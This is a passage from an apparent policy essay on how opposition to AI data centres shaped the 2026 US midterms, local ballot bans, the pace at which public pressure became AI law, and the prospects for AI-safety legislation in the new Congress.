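Abbott lost anyway, to a Democrat who promised to halt data-centre construction. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. In Congress, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats ahead by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

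When an NBC exit poll asked about data centres, and possibly AI as well, 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters were asked about data centres, while *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, refers to "AI and data centers". Neither wording shows that these 56% of voters were thinking about the safety of AI models.

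People can also call several issues crucial at once, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher among voters' concerns. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. That is consistent with the issue winning votes for Democrats, but people may also have adopted the position of candidates they already liked.

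Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence of public opinion. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local contests, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reported another count, of 47 measures, in which opponents of data centres had won 44 and lost one, with two undecided. The counts differ partly because there are several ways to vote against a data centre. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents rejected four zoning changes, and in Piqua they removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta.

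These votes created binding rules quickly, and some will be hard to undo. Voters in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that only another public vote can reverse it, so a later council can't drop the ban once residents stop attending meetings. The ban is also easy to enforce, since neighbours will notice if somebody starts to build.

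According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), data centre projects that have permits or are already under construction are expected to go ahead largely as planned despite the new limits. The restrictions will therefore affect later projects more than the 200-plus that were already planned or being built in Ohio.

### How quickly pressure became law

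| Response to the 2023 wave | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments to the White House | 8 |
| US executive order | 11 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI begin | 32 |
| California's frontier AI law takes effect | 37 |

The faster responses were also easier to abandon. A company can rewrite a promise, and a president can revoke an order in an afternoon, but repealing a statute requires a legislative majority and usually a public debate. This fits Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute last longer than those created by executive action. Public pressure shares the credit for the slower laws with legislators, experts and some developers, who worked on them for years, often with little public attention.

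If the 2026 wave of public pressure follows the same timetable, binding federal duties would arrive in 2029, long after the media have stopped covering the summer's break-ins. Congress already has several bills that could shorten the wait, as an existing bill did in the EU.

The threat of a ballot measure can also make legislators act faster. Years of vague unease about data collection had produced little until 2018, when a campaign group in California gathered enough signatures for a vote on strict privacy rules. Facing a deadline, state legislators passed their own privacy law within about a week so that the group would withdraw its version. Two years later voters strengthened the law and created a separate agency to enforce it. About twenty states have since passed similar laws.

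Campaigners in Ohio are trying something similar with a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts. They need valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the latest election for governor. Record turnout in November will probably raise that requirement from 413,387 to over 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). High public interest helped to win the local votes, but it has also made this requirement harder to meet. The campaigners have gathered about 150,000 signatures since April, or roughly 20,000 a month. At that rate they would need until early 2028, too late for the vote they want in November 2027.

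### Could elections keep up the pressure?

Americans elect the House every two years, so if AI is an issue in each election, politicians have a reason to remember it between accidents, which happen irregularly. Campaigners also have local organisations to maintain public interest, with more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing data centres by early 2026.

In the earlier invented example, with an accident every four years, inspections fell to 12 a year just before the next one. If an election produced the same jump every two years, inspections would average 77 a year, with a low of 38. A standing agency that made the effects of each accident last twice as long would produce the same figures. In this example, frequent elections can keep inspections as high as an agency would, as long as voters keep caring about AI.

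That condition may not hold, because much of the opposition to data centres has little to do with AI safety. An August survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

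These answers make up about a fifth of the reasons in those four groups. If only a fifth of each jump in the example went into inspecting AI models, the average would be 19 and the low point 12, no better than the low point with accidents alone. This split is crude because one person could give several reasons, but it shows how a powerful movement can add little to the enforcement of safety rules.

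Politicians could satisfy many of these voters without regulating AI models. They could make data centres pay for new power lines, use less water or move further from houses. After the elections, an industry group announced a voluntary pledge on these subjects, including power and water supplies. A developer could fully keep the pledge without testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

The two issues are somewhat connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose data centres near their homes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". If he is right, cheaper electricity won't end the opposition. But voters' fear of losing their jobs still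 gives politicians little reason to ask whether a developer has tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons.

Data-centre bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, or they might just move construction to other states or countries. Either way, they don't make developers test the models they already have.

### What the new Congress can do

Some new members of Congress want to regulate AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat in the House and proposes fines for breaking independently verified safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency. Crowell & Moring also describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

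Democrats disagree about who in Congress should lead work on AI. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a senator's proposal for a new committee devoted to AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own areas of responsibility. On 1 December, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader. His rival, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee with the House, while Schumer hadn't taken a position.

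A permanent AI committee would have staff and a reason to hold hearings in quiet years, so it could carry out the "police patrols" that McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress tends to avoid. The House already has a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus cannot compel a company to answer questions.

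The president can also veto any new bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects him to veto heavy regulation, though Londono works for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

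A majority that large is possible on some subjects. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. The vote was only procedural, but the same votes on the final bill would be enough to override a veto. No bill on the safety of frontier models has shown comparable support, and Republicans who are worried about their seats can point to lower electricity bills more easily than to a safety test that a developer completed.

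State governments don't face that veto. Democrats took full control of six more states in November and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These attorneys general could enforce laws like California's if their states passed them, but many of the winning candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance.
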